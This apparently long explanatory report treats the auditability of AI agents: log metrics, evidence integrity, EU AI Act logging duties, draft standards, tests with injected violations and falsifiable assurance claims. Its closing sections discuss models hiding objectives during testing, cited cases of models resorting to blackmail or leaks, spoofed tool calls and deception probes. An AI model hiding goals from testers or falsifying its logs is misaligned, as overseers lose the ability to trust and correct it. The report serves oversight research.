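| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness (AC): share of actions with a full chain. Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered |
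| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Integrity strength (IS): a level from 0 to 3. Verification cost: time needed to verify the whole record |

A shop can do well on four of these and still fail the other one. Suppose its rule were that staff approve every refund, whatever the amount. Its log has an entry for each of 100 refunds, with the order number and the approval, but without the amount, the account or the outcome. The two metrics for action recoverability are:

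ACR = recorded actions ÷ all relevant actions = 100 ÷ 100 = 1

RF = average of (details recorded ÷ details needed) = 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

An auditor can check the rule and identify the approver but still not know how much money left the shop or where it went. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a log records a database call but omits the query and the returned data.

Lifecycle coverage fails if the log has full entries for a rejected attempt and the successful one that followed, but doesn't mark the second as a retry of the first. The auditor can see what the agent did but can't tell whether it was handling one complaint or two. In Nian and colleagues' example, the record instead omits a blocked email and the later approval. They count tool calls and approvals as policy-relevant actions, so that omission would also lower the action coverage rate. Gap burden is included because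 a phase coverage of 0.9 could mean one missing step or a thousand. Neither metric shows whether a phase never happened or just wasn't recorded, and Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to mark the start and end of each phase.

A rule against paying refunds to customers under fraud review illustrates policy checkability. If the log describes each refund in full but does not show whether a review was open at the time, an auditor cannot decide whether the refund complied. One missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the system logs. If the fraud team added its list of open reviews to the records every Friday, the auditor could decide, but a breach on Monday would have a detection latency of four days. This analysis applies only to structural policies, meaning rules that a program can check.

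Responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the shop uses a complaints agent and a refunds agent, and the log records every handoff and every refund but no identifier that links them. On a busy afternoon, nobody can tell which handoff led to the £75 refund. If every refund has a chain of four links and the auditor can recover only the two nearest the payment, attribution completeness is 0 and the average depth is 2. When several components jointly cause an outcome, the auditor has to recover a network instead of a chain.

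Software development has the same problem. A commit, the saved record of a change to a program, shows what changed but not which agent session produced it, which model and tools the agent used, or whether a person reviewed the result. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed statement that links each commit to the sessions behind it. Both work for JFrog, a software company, and they describe the design but do not report any use of it.

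A log that contains everything an auditor wants still lacks evidence integrity if it is kept in an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit. The auditor then has no reason to trust its contents. Nian and colleagues grade integrity from no protection (level 0) to append-only storage (level 1), hash chains (level 2) and digital signatures that outsiders can verify (level 3). A higher level does not always include the protection of the levels below it. For example, someone with full control of a hash-chained log can change an entry and recompute the whole chain, which append-only storage would prevent. Signing an existing log protects it only against changes made after the signing.

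None of the four levels shows that the entries were true or complete when they were recorded. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal security evaluation. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Signing such a transcript would preserve the spoofed call.

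### How much is enough

To turn the metrics into a definition, Nian and colleagues ask each deployment to set its own thresholds, written τ. An execution, meaning one run of the agent, is auditable with respect to a set of policies, a record and those thresholds if:

ACR ≥ τ₁, RF ≥ τ₂, LPC ≥ τ₃, GB ≤ τ₄, SPDR ≥ τ₅, AC ≥ τ₆ and IS ≥ τ₇

The other three metrics describe how convenient an audit would be and do not count. Nian and colleagues say the thresholds depend on the risks, policies and regulations, but give no guidance on how to choose them.

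Meeting a threshold of this kind is not enough to verify a claim about every action. If a firm sends 50,000 emails, an action coverage rate of 0.999 means that 50 of them have no entry. The firm could then meet its threshold and still be unable to tell from its records whether a person approved every email. A high average can also hide a problem in the actions that matter most, because record fidelity gives a £5 refund the same weight as a £5,000 one.

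Several of these numbers are also hard to measure on a live system. Calculating the action coverage rate, for example, requires a count of all relevant actions, and the agent's log can't be relied on for that count because it may be missing some. Developers can measure the rate in a test, where they know what the agent did, or estimate it from an independent record such as the mail gateway's log. An assurance case that quotes a coverage rate should therefore identify the source of the total count.

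### Are there exactly five dimensions?

Nian and colleagues argue that the list is complete because the verdict has five elements, each element needs its own condition, and each condition can fail while the others hold. Among possible additions, they count timeliness under detection latency and interpretability under record fidelity, and they treat privacy as a constraint on collecting evidence. They acknowledge that this is not a formal proof and that robots or real-time systems might need more dimensions.

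The weak point is that they chose the form of the verdict themselves. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) starts from the act of deciding and specifies six properties that a record needs so that someone can reconstruct the decision. One could also argue for fewer than five, because policy checkability describes how the records fit a particular rule and follows automatically once they contain every field that the rule needs.

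The treatment of timeliness doesn't quite work either, because detection latency is one of the three metrics that the definition ignores. An organization that takes two years to discover a breach could still meet the definition of auditable.

Access is probably the best candidate for a sixth dimension. Nian and colleagues say that an auditable system exposes its evidence, but none of their seven thresholds measures this. An organization could keep a perfect signed log and refuse to show it to anyone. Zhao and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, cover access by requiring that an auditor be able to obtain the records from named writers. The five dimensions make a good checklist for an assurance case if its author adds an item on access.

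Privacy may also deserve more attention. A full record of the refund agent's work contains customers' names, complaints and bank details, and data protection law gives the shop reason to keep as little of this as it can. Nian and colleagues mention redaction, restricted access and hashed summaries as possible solutions but have not established which would leave records good enough for an audit.

### Three sets of measurements

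People can work on auditability at three points. Before deployment, they can scan the code for likely gaps, but they cannot see what the agent will do. During operation, software can intercept and record actions, but only those that pass through it. Afterwards, an auditor can piece together the surviving evidence but cannot restore a field that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues offer one set of measurements for each point, all from tools they built themselves.

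Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, a program that looks for insecure patterns in code. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it. Nian and colleagues treat these findings as a lower bound on the auditability gap, because they reason that a system without basic security will not produce trustworthy records.

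That reasoning is loose, because a refund tool can accept any amount the model sends and still record it accurately. The count is also uncertain, since only 134 of the 617 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. A later version of the program produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false positives. OpenClaw is a different kind of system, so the proportion may differ for the six projects, but the 617 findings are better read as warnings than as defects. Some of the six projects, such as Generative Agents and MLAgentBench, are also research software rather than commercial products.

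The measurements of Aegis in operation are more convincing. Aegis is a program that sits between the model's tool call and the tool. It scans the arguments, applies the operator's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the added delay. These figures do not include the time spent waiting for a person to approve a held call.

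Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. By Tan's calculation for tests with no failures, Aegis could still miss up to about 6 per cent of attacks, and even that limit holds only if real attacks resemble the 48 the researchers selected. The test is therefore weak evidence of how secure Aegis is, but it does show that overhead is a poor reason for keeping no record. Aegis records which component made each call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

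For cases where logs are missing, Nian and colleagues use implicit execution tracing, in which each agent's choice of words carries a faint statistical signal tied to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text, even if somebody has removed the agents' names. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the right agent.

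When a test removed all agent identifiers, the method's attribution score fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent for rival methods. Nian and colleagues call this result "non-trivial". Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, but the rival methods scored so far below this that the measure must be stricter than simple guessing. Nian and colleagues have not tested the method against deliberate attempts to destroy the signal.

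This form of recovery is limited. Somebody has to build the signal into the agents before they write anything, and then keep the keys. Both are themselves evidence requirements. The method might show which agent wrote the closing message to the customer, but not whether anyone approved the £75.

Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five dimensions on one deployed system, carried out a complete audit, or examined any commercial agents. Independent researchers would also need to repeat the three studies.

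### The Auditability Card

Developers often publish a "model card", a short document that describes how a model performs and where it falls short. Nian and colleagues propose a similar card for agent systems, with one question for each dimension and another about missing logs. They fill in an example for Aegis:

| Question | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with full arguments, output, time and policy decision |
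| Which phases do the records cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not chains of delegation |
| Which policies can a program check? | Configurable structural rules, with the decision stored beside each call |
| What responsibility chain is available? | The immediate executor and the session, with earlier links only in part |
| What protects the records from modification? | Signed, hash-chained entries (level 3) |
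| What happens when logs are missing or detached? | No built-in recovery, so an audit depends on outside evidence |

The last answer is the most useful because a product brochure would leave it out. The card takes little work to complete, and an agent framework could fill in part of it automatically from its own settings. However, it requires only descriptions, not numbers, so a developer could answer all six questions without measuring anything, and a buyer could not check the answers. It also has no line for who writes each record or who can obtain it. Zhao and colleagues use the card's answers to help fill in their worksheet for a particular claim, which covers both.

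### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the AI Act will make some records compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), says that records should make it possible to trace these systems, verify that they comply and monitor how they operate.

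Several other articles affect the logs:

- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, intervene, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.
- Article 19 sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs, as *Right to History* (2026) notes.
- Article 21 gives national authorities access to the logs on request, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).
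- Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to monitor it and keep its logs.

Articles 19 and 21 deal with the access problem that the five dimensions leave out, at least for regulators.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. The shop's refund agent probably does not, but an agent that screens job applications might, because employment is one of the fields in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that a system is not high-risk merely because it belongs to one of these fields. It also notes that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability but leaves the technical design open. Singapore's framework for agentic AI also lists traceability and auditability as requirements.

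None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted an amendment postponing them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore launch a screening agent in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 12, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. For agents, much will depend on whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change.

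Suppose the company claims that a recruiter reviews every rejection. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events, and a basic log might show when the agent rejected each applicant. But it need not show whether a recruiter opened the application, what the recruiter saw or how long the review took. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the more general point that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without being evidence that effective oversight was possible. If the company keeps its logs for only the minimum six months, an applicant who complains after eight months may find no logs left to check.

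The records may also be scattered. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* notes that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log contains all of it. An auditor could therefore struggle to reconstruct the rejection even if each log met the recording duty.

People who must comply with oversight rules do not yet agree on what their records should contain. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a discussion forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that an operator needs a recorded decision, with a reason, for each consequential action. Its example is an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data, where each step looks harmless but the sequence amounts to theft. A commenter, Remy Wehrung, replied that the company should first have to explain why it gave one agent all three permissions. An assurance case needs both the explanation and the records, because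 the permissions are part of the design and only runtime records can show how the agent used them. The post is not official guidance and promotes a particular open-source tool. It also asks whether official assessors want to see records per action, per session or as a daily total, and describes this as the biggest uncertainty that deployers report.

### Draft standards and the missing record

Technical standards could settle some of this. Most of the relevant ones are still drafts, with the following status when Zhao and colleagues reviewed them in September 2026:

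| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events in AI systems | Final draft, at ISO's stage 50.20 since 28 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | European standard on logging | "Under approval" on 29 September 2026 |
| IETF draft on an AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | How agents identify themselves and obtain permission | First working-group version, September 2026 |
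| NIST AI 300-1 | Public documentation for datasets and models | Initial public draft, July 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI systems | Initial public draft, August 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Security risks of agents | Published in December 2025 |

The two logging standards will probably matter most in Europe. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes both as serving Article 12. The European one was still at the enquiry stage when Smith wrote in June and has since moved forward. Once the EU has formally adopted a standard for this purpose, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Such a standard could therefore largely determine what an Article 12 log contains. The German standards body DIN is already preparing a national edition of ISO/IEC 24970, which, according to its published summary, covers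 "requirements for logging of events in AI systems". The summary does not indicate whether the standard connects events to particular claims, and Zhao and colleagues could not read the text of either standard.

They did read the others. The firm's claim that a person approves every external email shows what is missing. The draft from the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, comes closest to supporting that claim. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields, so that people can reconstruct what an agent did and what authority it had. It also does not treat a confirmation in an agent's interface, like the click in the March example, as an authorization by itself.

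However, the seven fields include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log could therefore meet the minimum and still lack the recipient, which an auditor needs to check P-7. In its entry on tool misuse, OWASP, a security community, does recommend logging such arguments. AIMS also leaves the policy and the criteria for compliance to each operator, and it creates no legal duty because it is a draft.

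The documents from NIST, the American standards agency, have a different gap. AI 300-1 covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for an approval step or the version of a spending limit. AI 200-2 warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". That is a reason to be cautious about test scores, but it does not help anyone check what a deployed agent did.

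Kainan and Hershman propose a format for coding agents that is designed with accountability in mind. Every statement must name an owner, but the field for reviewers is optional. A company could therefore produce a valid, signed statement for every commit and still have no evidence for the claim that a person reviewed all the commits.

Broad standards cannot anticipate every claim, so some of this is unavoidable, but Zhao and colleagues suggest three additions that would help. Documentation templates could cover versioned system controls such as approval steps. Authorization standards could tie each approval to the exact arguments it covers. Logging guidance could recommend that operators name a second writer, such as a gateway or an authorization server, for every kind of consequential action and routinely compare its records with the agent's. To limit the privacy cost, the second writer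 would keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, so the operator has to write that rule first.

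## Falsifiability: testing before deployment whether a claim could fail

An assurance claim is falsifiable when its author can name, in advance, an obtainable record that would contradict it. The firm's March email claim would be contradicted by a delivery entry for an attachment, together with a complete grant log that shows no grant covering it. No such record comes to mind for the claim "our agent treats customers responsibly". The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, but he required only that some observation could conflict with the theory, whereas an auditor must also be able to obtain the evidence.

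A claim can have all four elements of an auditable claim (policy, scope, records and decision rule) and still be impossible to contradict. Suppose the shop's decision rule returns "contradicted" if the agent's log contains a refund above £50 with no approval, but the harness writes an entry only after it has received an approval. No entry could then trigger the rule. A simple check is to ask the author of each claim to write a mock record that would contradict the claim, then ask the developers whether the system could produce that record.

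### False, uncheckable and untested

People often confuse a false claim with one that nobody can check or one that nobody has tested. Take the shop's claim that staff approve every refund above £50:

- The claim is false if the agent paid £75 without approval, whether or not anyone ever finds out.
- The claim is uncheckable if the shop keeps no record of approvals.
- The claim is untested if the shop keeps good records but nobody has compared them, or tried to make the agent pay without approval.

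The shop would fix a false claim by changing the agent or the payment service, an uncheckable claim by changing its records, and an untested claim by running the test. An uncheckable claim gets the verdict "undecidable", while an untested one has no verdict yet. Confusing these kinds of claim usually favours the operator. For example, a manager could truthfully offer the reassurance "We know of no unapproved refunds" in a shop where nobody had looked for any.

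A claim can also be both false and uncheckable, which is the worst combination because the shop keeps losing money without finding out. The shop can discover that a claim is uncheckable before the agent has done anything, using only the list of policies and the log format. Safety performance indicators, which a team measures against thresholds while the system is in service, come too late to prevent the problem because the early records will already lack whatever the log format left out.

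### Checking the log format against the policies

Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about log formats. Let F be the set of fields that an auditor needs in order to decide whether the agent followed policy π. If at least one field in F is absent from every entry that could bear on the policy, then:

π(L) = ⊥

Here L is the audit record and ⊥ means "undecidable". The proof takes one step. The auditor needs every field in F to decide the policy, and the entries together lack at least one of them. Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result. It is useful because it depends only on which fields the format has, so a team can apply it to an empty log.

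Suppose the shop's log format has seven fields: the order number, order price, card used for the order, refund amount, card refunded, time of payment and name of the approver. It has no field for the time of approval. The shop has five policies:

| Policy | Fields needed | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the price of the order | Order price, refund amount | Yes |
| The money returns to the card that paid | Card used, card refunded | Yes |
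| Each order gets at most one refund | Order number, refund amount | Yes |
| Staff approve any refund above £50 before the agent pays it | Refund amount, approver, time of approval, time of payment | No |
| An approval expires after 24 hours | Approver, time of approval, time of payment | No |

For this log format, the structural policy decidability rate (SPDR), one of the auditability metrics, is:

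SPDR = decidable policies ÷ all policies = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

If the developers add the time of approval, which might take them ten minutes before launch, the rate rises to 1. The field does not have to be in the agent's own log, because Nian and colleagues count the fields from all the entries about an event. The time could come from an approval system's own records, which an auditor would probably trust more.

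The proposition is a little too strict, because its proof treats every field on the list as indispensable. If the log shows a £75 refund with no approver's name, and the shop knows that the log always captures the name, then the agent broke the approval rule, even if the time is also missing. Without the time, however, the shop cannot show that a large refund complied. It would therefore be better to make two lists for each policy, one of the fields that would reveal a breach and one of the fields that would establish compliance.

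The rate also gives every policy the same weight. The two undecidable policies here control large payments, so a rate of 0.6 overstates how well the shop can check its agent. Even a rate of 1 shows only that the log has fields for the necessary information. The harness may still leave a field blank or fail to record a refund at all. If it omits a second refund for the same order, the agent will appear to have followed the third policy in the table.

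### Listing the reasons for doubt

Finding problems like the missing refund requires thinking about how the evidence could mislead. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong, such as Toulmin's rebuttal in the press example, "unless somebody has taken the cage off". In *Eliminative Argumentation*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built a method around defeaters. They argue that finding and removing reasons to doubt a claim justifies more confidence in it than accumulating favourable evidence does.

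There are three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust a piece of evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion might not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

Take the claim that every external action is logged. The firm compares the agent's log with the mail gateway's log, finds that they match, and concludes that the claim holds. Somebody trying to defeat this argument might write:

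| Doubt | Type | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can upload a file through a web form, and nothing logs the upload | Rebutting | Take away the browser, or route its traffic through a proxy that keeps its own log |
| The gateway loses entries when it restarts | Undermining | Restart it during a trial and look for every test email |
| A person also uses the agent's email account, so the gateway's entries mix two senders | Undermining | Have the gateway record which program sent each email |
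| The comparison only counts emails, so a missing entry and an invented one cancel out | Undercutting | Match individual emails in both directions, using a shared identifier and the recipient |

Zhao and colleagues recommend the fixes for the last two doubts in their worked example, although they do not use the term "defeater".

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number identified. If the firm removes every doubt except the one about the web form, its score is 3|4, read as "three out of four". They do not mean this as a probability of 75 per cent, and it would be a very poor estimate of one, because the remaining doubt could defeat the claim by itself. An agent that is trying to send a file and finds email blocked may well try the browser.

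A team can also get a perfect score by listing very few doubts. A careful team that lists twenty and removes seventeen will score lower than a careless one that lists two and removes both. The list is therefore more informative than the score, and someone who did not build the system should add to it. The method is still more practical than a general request to "gather evidence", because each row describes a specific task and most of the tasks can be done before launch.

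### Testing the audit with known violations

The auditor, whether a person or a program, can also make mistakes when comparing the logs. Zhao and colleagues propose testing the auditor with violations whose details the testers already know. The testers would keep a complete reference copy of the records, then delete fields or whole records from other copies. They would also trim a log and sign it again, as a dishonest operator who holds the signing key could. The auditor would have to give a verdict on each copy.

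A test set for the email agent might look like this. Each row is a separate trial of the claim that every email with an attachment complied with P-7.

| What the testers do | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Send only approved emails and supply every record | Supported |
| Send one unapproved email and supply every record | Contradicted |
| Send one unapproved email, then delete the grant log for that hour | Undecidable, because a grant might have existed |
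| Send an approved file to the wrong person, then delete the recipient from the agent and delivery logs | Undecidable |
| Send one unapproved email, cut it out of the agent's log and sign the log again | Contradicted, if the delivery log identifies the agent as the sender |
| Do the same, and withhold the delivery log | Undecidable |

The last two rows help expose weak audits. The trimmed log carries a valid signature, so an auditor who only checks signatures will find nothing wrong. The first row is also needed because without it an auditor could do well by being suspicious of everything.

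Zhao and colleagues would count correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers and false "contradicted" verdicts, and they would time each check. It would be sensible to count false "supported" verdicts separately, because probably nobody will recheck a mistaken report that all is well, whereas an operator will complain about a wrongly reported breach and somebody will look again.

They say they did not run this test, so there is no evidence yet on how well auditors would do. The closest result they cite is from a preprint, whose researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of the 28, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them. This experiment tested only the logs, and an auditor with access to the external log could still make mistakes when comparing it.

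### What DEMM-Bench found

In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) ran an experiment with deliberately damaged records. The paper starts from a December 2025 report that Antigravity, a coding agent, had wiped a D drive. The damage was obvious, but an investigator would still have to establish who or what had authorized the command. Solozobov's Decision Evidence Maturity Model (DEMM) divides such an inquiry into eight properties of a single decision: who acted, on whose authority, what the action was, which policy applied, what the decision was based on, which data or resources it touched, which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use, and how strongly the evidence verifies all this.

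The benchmark contains 64 synthetic cases. They cover eight kinds of record, such as provenance graphs, delegation tokens and tool-firewall logs, and eight conditions, with eight cases per condition. In one condition the records are complete. In the other seven, a program removes something or introduces a contradiction. A checker then has to say whether the remaining records are sufficient. It overclaims when it answers "sufficient" although at least one necessary property is missing or unclear:

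Overclaim rate = false "sufficient" answers ÷ all cases

Solozobov tried three very simple rules. The first accepts a case if it contains any trace linked to the decision, the second if it contains any signed or chained ledger entry, and the third if any record passes a format check.

| Change to the records | "There is a trace" | "There is a ledger entry" | "The format is valid" |
|---|---|---|---|
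| None | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| No delegation or approval records | Overclaims | Overclaims | Overclaims |
| No policy records | Overclaims | Overclaims | Overclaims |
| Conflicting identities | Overclaims | Overclaims | Overclaims |
| No model, prompt or tool versions | Overclaims | Correct | Overclaims |
| Only the final action remains | Overclaims | Correct | Overclaims |
| Some links between records missing | Overclaims | Overclaims | Correct |
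| Only later documents remain | Correct | Correct | Overclaims |
| Overclaim rate | 75% | 50% | 75% |

All three rules failed when the approval records were missing, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a log as evidence of human approval.

The percentages deserve little weight. In every cell of the table, the rule was right on all eight cases or wrong on all eight, so the 64 cases give about as much information as eight would. Solozobov also built 56 of the 64 to be insufficient, so a rule that always answers "sufficient" would overclaim on 87.5 per cent of them. The results show how these rules respond to particular kinds of damage, but Solozobov states that they do not estimate how often such damage occurs in practice.

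Two stricter rules did not overclaim. One of them requires only four familiar items: a model or system card, an audit trail, a provenance graph and a compliance package. Solozobov warns that an organization could have all four and still lack the approval for a specific decision. That is surely right, but the benchmark contains no such case, because this rule would have overclaimed on it. Such a case would be the most interesting one to add.

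Solozobov's own scorer, which examines the eight properties separately, also made no overclaims. On whole cases, it did no better than the four-item checklist. On individual properties, where each answer is either "sufficient" or "insufficient", it was correct 56.25 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. On the property of what the action was, it scored 25 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The same person designed the model, the benchmark, the labelling rules and the scorer, and reports these weak results openly. The experiment is most useful as a test that other teams can repeat by deleting the approvals from logs in their own format and checking whether their reviewers notice.

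### Trying to make the agent break a rule

Deleting records shows whether anyone would notice a violation, but before launch a team also wants to know whether the agent will commit one. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes how to look for violations systematically in systems where several agents work together. The software, which had not yet been built, would record each step of a run, including the acting agent, its action, the result and the supporting evidence. It would then check the record against contracts, which are rules that a program can evaluate. Some contracts apply to a single step, such as a rule that an agent may call only the services it has permission to use. Others apply to the whole run, such as a rule that a verification step must come shortly before any action with outside effects.

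The testers make small changes to the agent's surroundings and look for the cheapest one that causes a violation:

minimize cost(δ), subject to: the run under δ breaks at least one contract

Here δ is a set of changes, such as rewording a request, delaying a service or adding an untrusted note to the agent's memory. It counts as larger when it changes more words or introduces more faults, or more severe ones. A successful search gives the team a sequence of events it can replay and shows the first step that went wrong. An unapproved payment that can be triggered by a single delayed reply is a much more urgent problem than one that takes a dozen coordinated changes.

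Some of these changes are ordinary faults, including timeouts, partial replies, out-of-date data and scrambled memory. Paduraru and colleagues require the system to detect a fault at step t by step t + w and take corrective action within w′ steps of detecting it. The final response must also satisfy every relevant contract. The containment rate is the share of faults for which all these conditions are met.

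Suppose the shop's payment service pays a £40 refund but its reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and tries again, and the customer receives £80. A better agent would first check whether the original refund had gone through. Test conversations with invented customers are unlikely to reveal the difference, because the payment service works in most of them, but a tester who deliberately drops the reply will find it in minutes.

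The same example shows a weakness of checking only the agent's trace. The trace contains one failed attempt and one success, so a contract that allows one successful refund per order will pass, even though the payment service's records contain two payments. Paduraru and colleagues would check their contracts against the trace, so a team that borrows the method should also compare the trace with records from the services the agent uses.

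Without a prototype or an empirical study, the method's practical value is uncertain. In an assurance case, a search that finds no violation could support the claim that none was found with the stated kinds of change and search budget, but not the claim that the agent never breaks the rule. Another team could contradict the narrower claim by repeating the search and finding a violation.

### The claim that an agent has no hidden objective

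All these methods assume that a violation would leave a trace. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues while concealing it from its testers. For example, a refund agent might follow every rule when it suspects a test, so that its trial records look perfect, but otherwise occasionally send a refund to an account it favours.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour cannot establish that a model has no such objective. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

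1. Laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives.
2. Behavioural tests record what a model does under test, and do not record what happens inside it.
3. A model that hides an objective during testing can leave the same record as a model that never had one.
4. A record that would look the same either way cannot show which kind of model produced it.
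5. So behavioural tests cannot support the claim that a model has no hidden objective, however well people design them.

The first premise is the weakest. Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, but checked only four against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also inferred what kind of access each document's evidence would require, which they acknowledge involves judgement. One of their main examples is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, under which human overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. This vague provision does not require proof about hidden objectives, and a developer could satisfy it with a fairly useless explanation tool. The rest of the argument does not depend on this premise, because it applies to any developer who makes the claim, whether or not a law requires it.

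The second premise is hard to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study that measured the internal state of reasoning models. It found that the models' intention to refuse a request dropped sharply just before they answered, which nobody could have seen by reading the output.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models distinguished tests from real use. These results make concealment plausible. But the experimenters caught the models misbehaving, so behavioural tests sometimes work.

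One can make the disagreement precise. Suppose a model with a hidden objective passes a single test with probability r, a model without one always passes, and the tests are independent. After n clean tests:

odds of a hidden objective = original odds × rⁿ

If r is 0.9, behavioural testing is excellent evidence, because fifty clean tests reduce the odds by a factor of nearly 200, but if r is 1, the tests don't change the odds at all. Seth and Sankarapu's argument is conclusive only for a model that conceals perfectly, but their critics need a reason to believe that r is well below 1, and clean test results cannot provide one. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize others like it. The argument therefore shows that behavioural evidence has an unknown weight here, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests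 but enough to rule out treating clean tests as proof.

This reasoning does not apply to every claim about a model. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present and can measure bias or robustness within stated bounds. They call an assurance claim "fragile", even if it is true, when independent people cannot reproduce the check or when the evidence is the wrong kind for the conclusion.

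### Looking inside the model, or changing the claim

When an agent omits an email from its log, the auditor can still find it in the mail gateway's record. Seth and Sankarapu want a similar second source of evidence from inside the model. One candidate is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to estimate, for example, whether it is being deceptive. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

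Those figures are impressive, but they come from scenarios researchers set up, so they knew which responses were deceptive. Nobody has comparable labels for a real hidden objective. Even a 1 per cent error rate would produce about 500 false alarms in 50,000 honest responses. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind game in which teams with interpretability tools beat a team without data access at uncovering a planted objective. The result is encouraging, but the teams differed in access as well as tools, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

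A proposed pilot would combine three kinds of internal evidence. A probe would detect when a request should trigger the behaviour being tested. A second test would disable parts of the model to see whether the behaviour weakened, and a third would compare the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the minimum scores in advance, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the test failed. This comes close to the definition of an auditable claim, because everyone would know beforehand what counts as failure. According to the proposal, the easier parts are feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but parts of the test remain out of reach for the largest models.

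The pilot could not test the claim that motivates the paper, that a model has no hidden objective. It accepts only claims that a model reliably does something specific in a stated context, such as refusing detailed help with making a biological weapon, and it excludes claims that nobody can check against a prepared set of examples. Seth and Sankarapu concede that their three kinds of evidence could prove as fragile as the behavioural tests, because a developer might train a model to produce the right internal signals even though those signals are unrelated to its behaviour in use. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu say governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

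To their credit, they say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests. The first condition is hard to check, because counting the objectives that evaluators find does not show how many they miss. Researchers would have to plant hidden objectives in test models and measure what share the evaluators catch, much as Zhao and colleagues would plant unapproved emails. This would give an estimate of r, at least for planted objectives.

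The best reply to the argument is to stop relying on the claim. Researchers in AI control design safeguards meant to limit the damage even if a model is working against its developers. The shop does not need to know its refund agent's goals if the payment service rejects any refund above £50 that a staff member has not approved. A tester can send requests for such refunds directly to the service and, in an afternoon, try to disprove the claim that it rejects them all.

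Seth and Sankarapu reply that control and internal evidence address different questions, and that laws often concern the model itself. That is a fair point about the law, but a shop owner deciding whether to deploy a refund agent mostly cares about the money. For narrow agents with few tools, an assurance case can rely almost entirely on the control claim.

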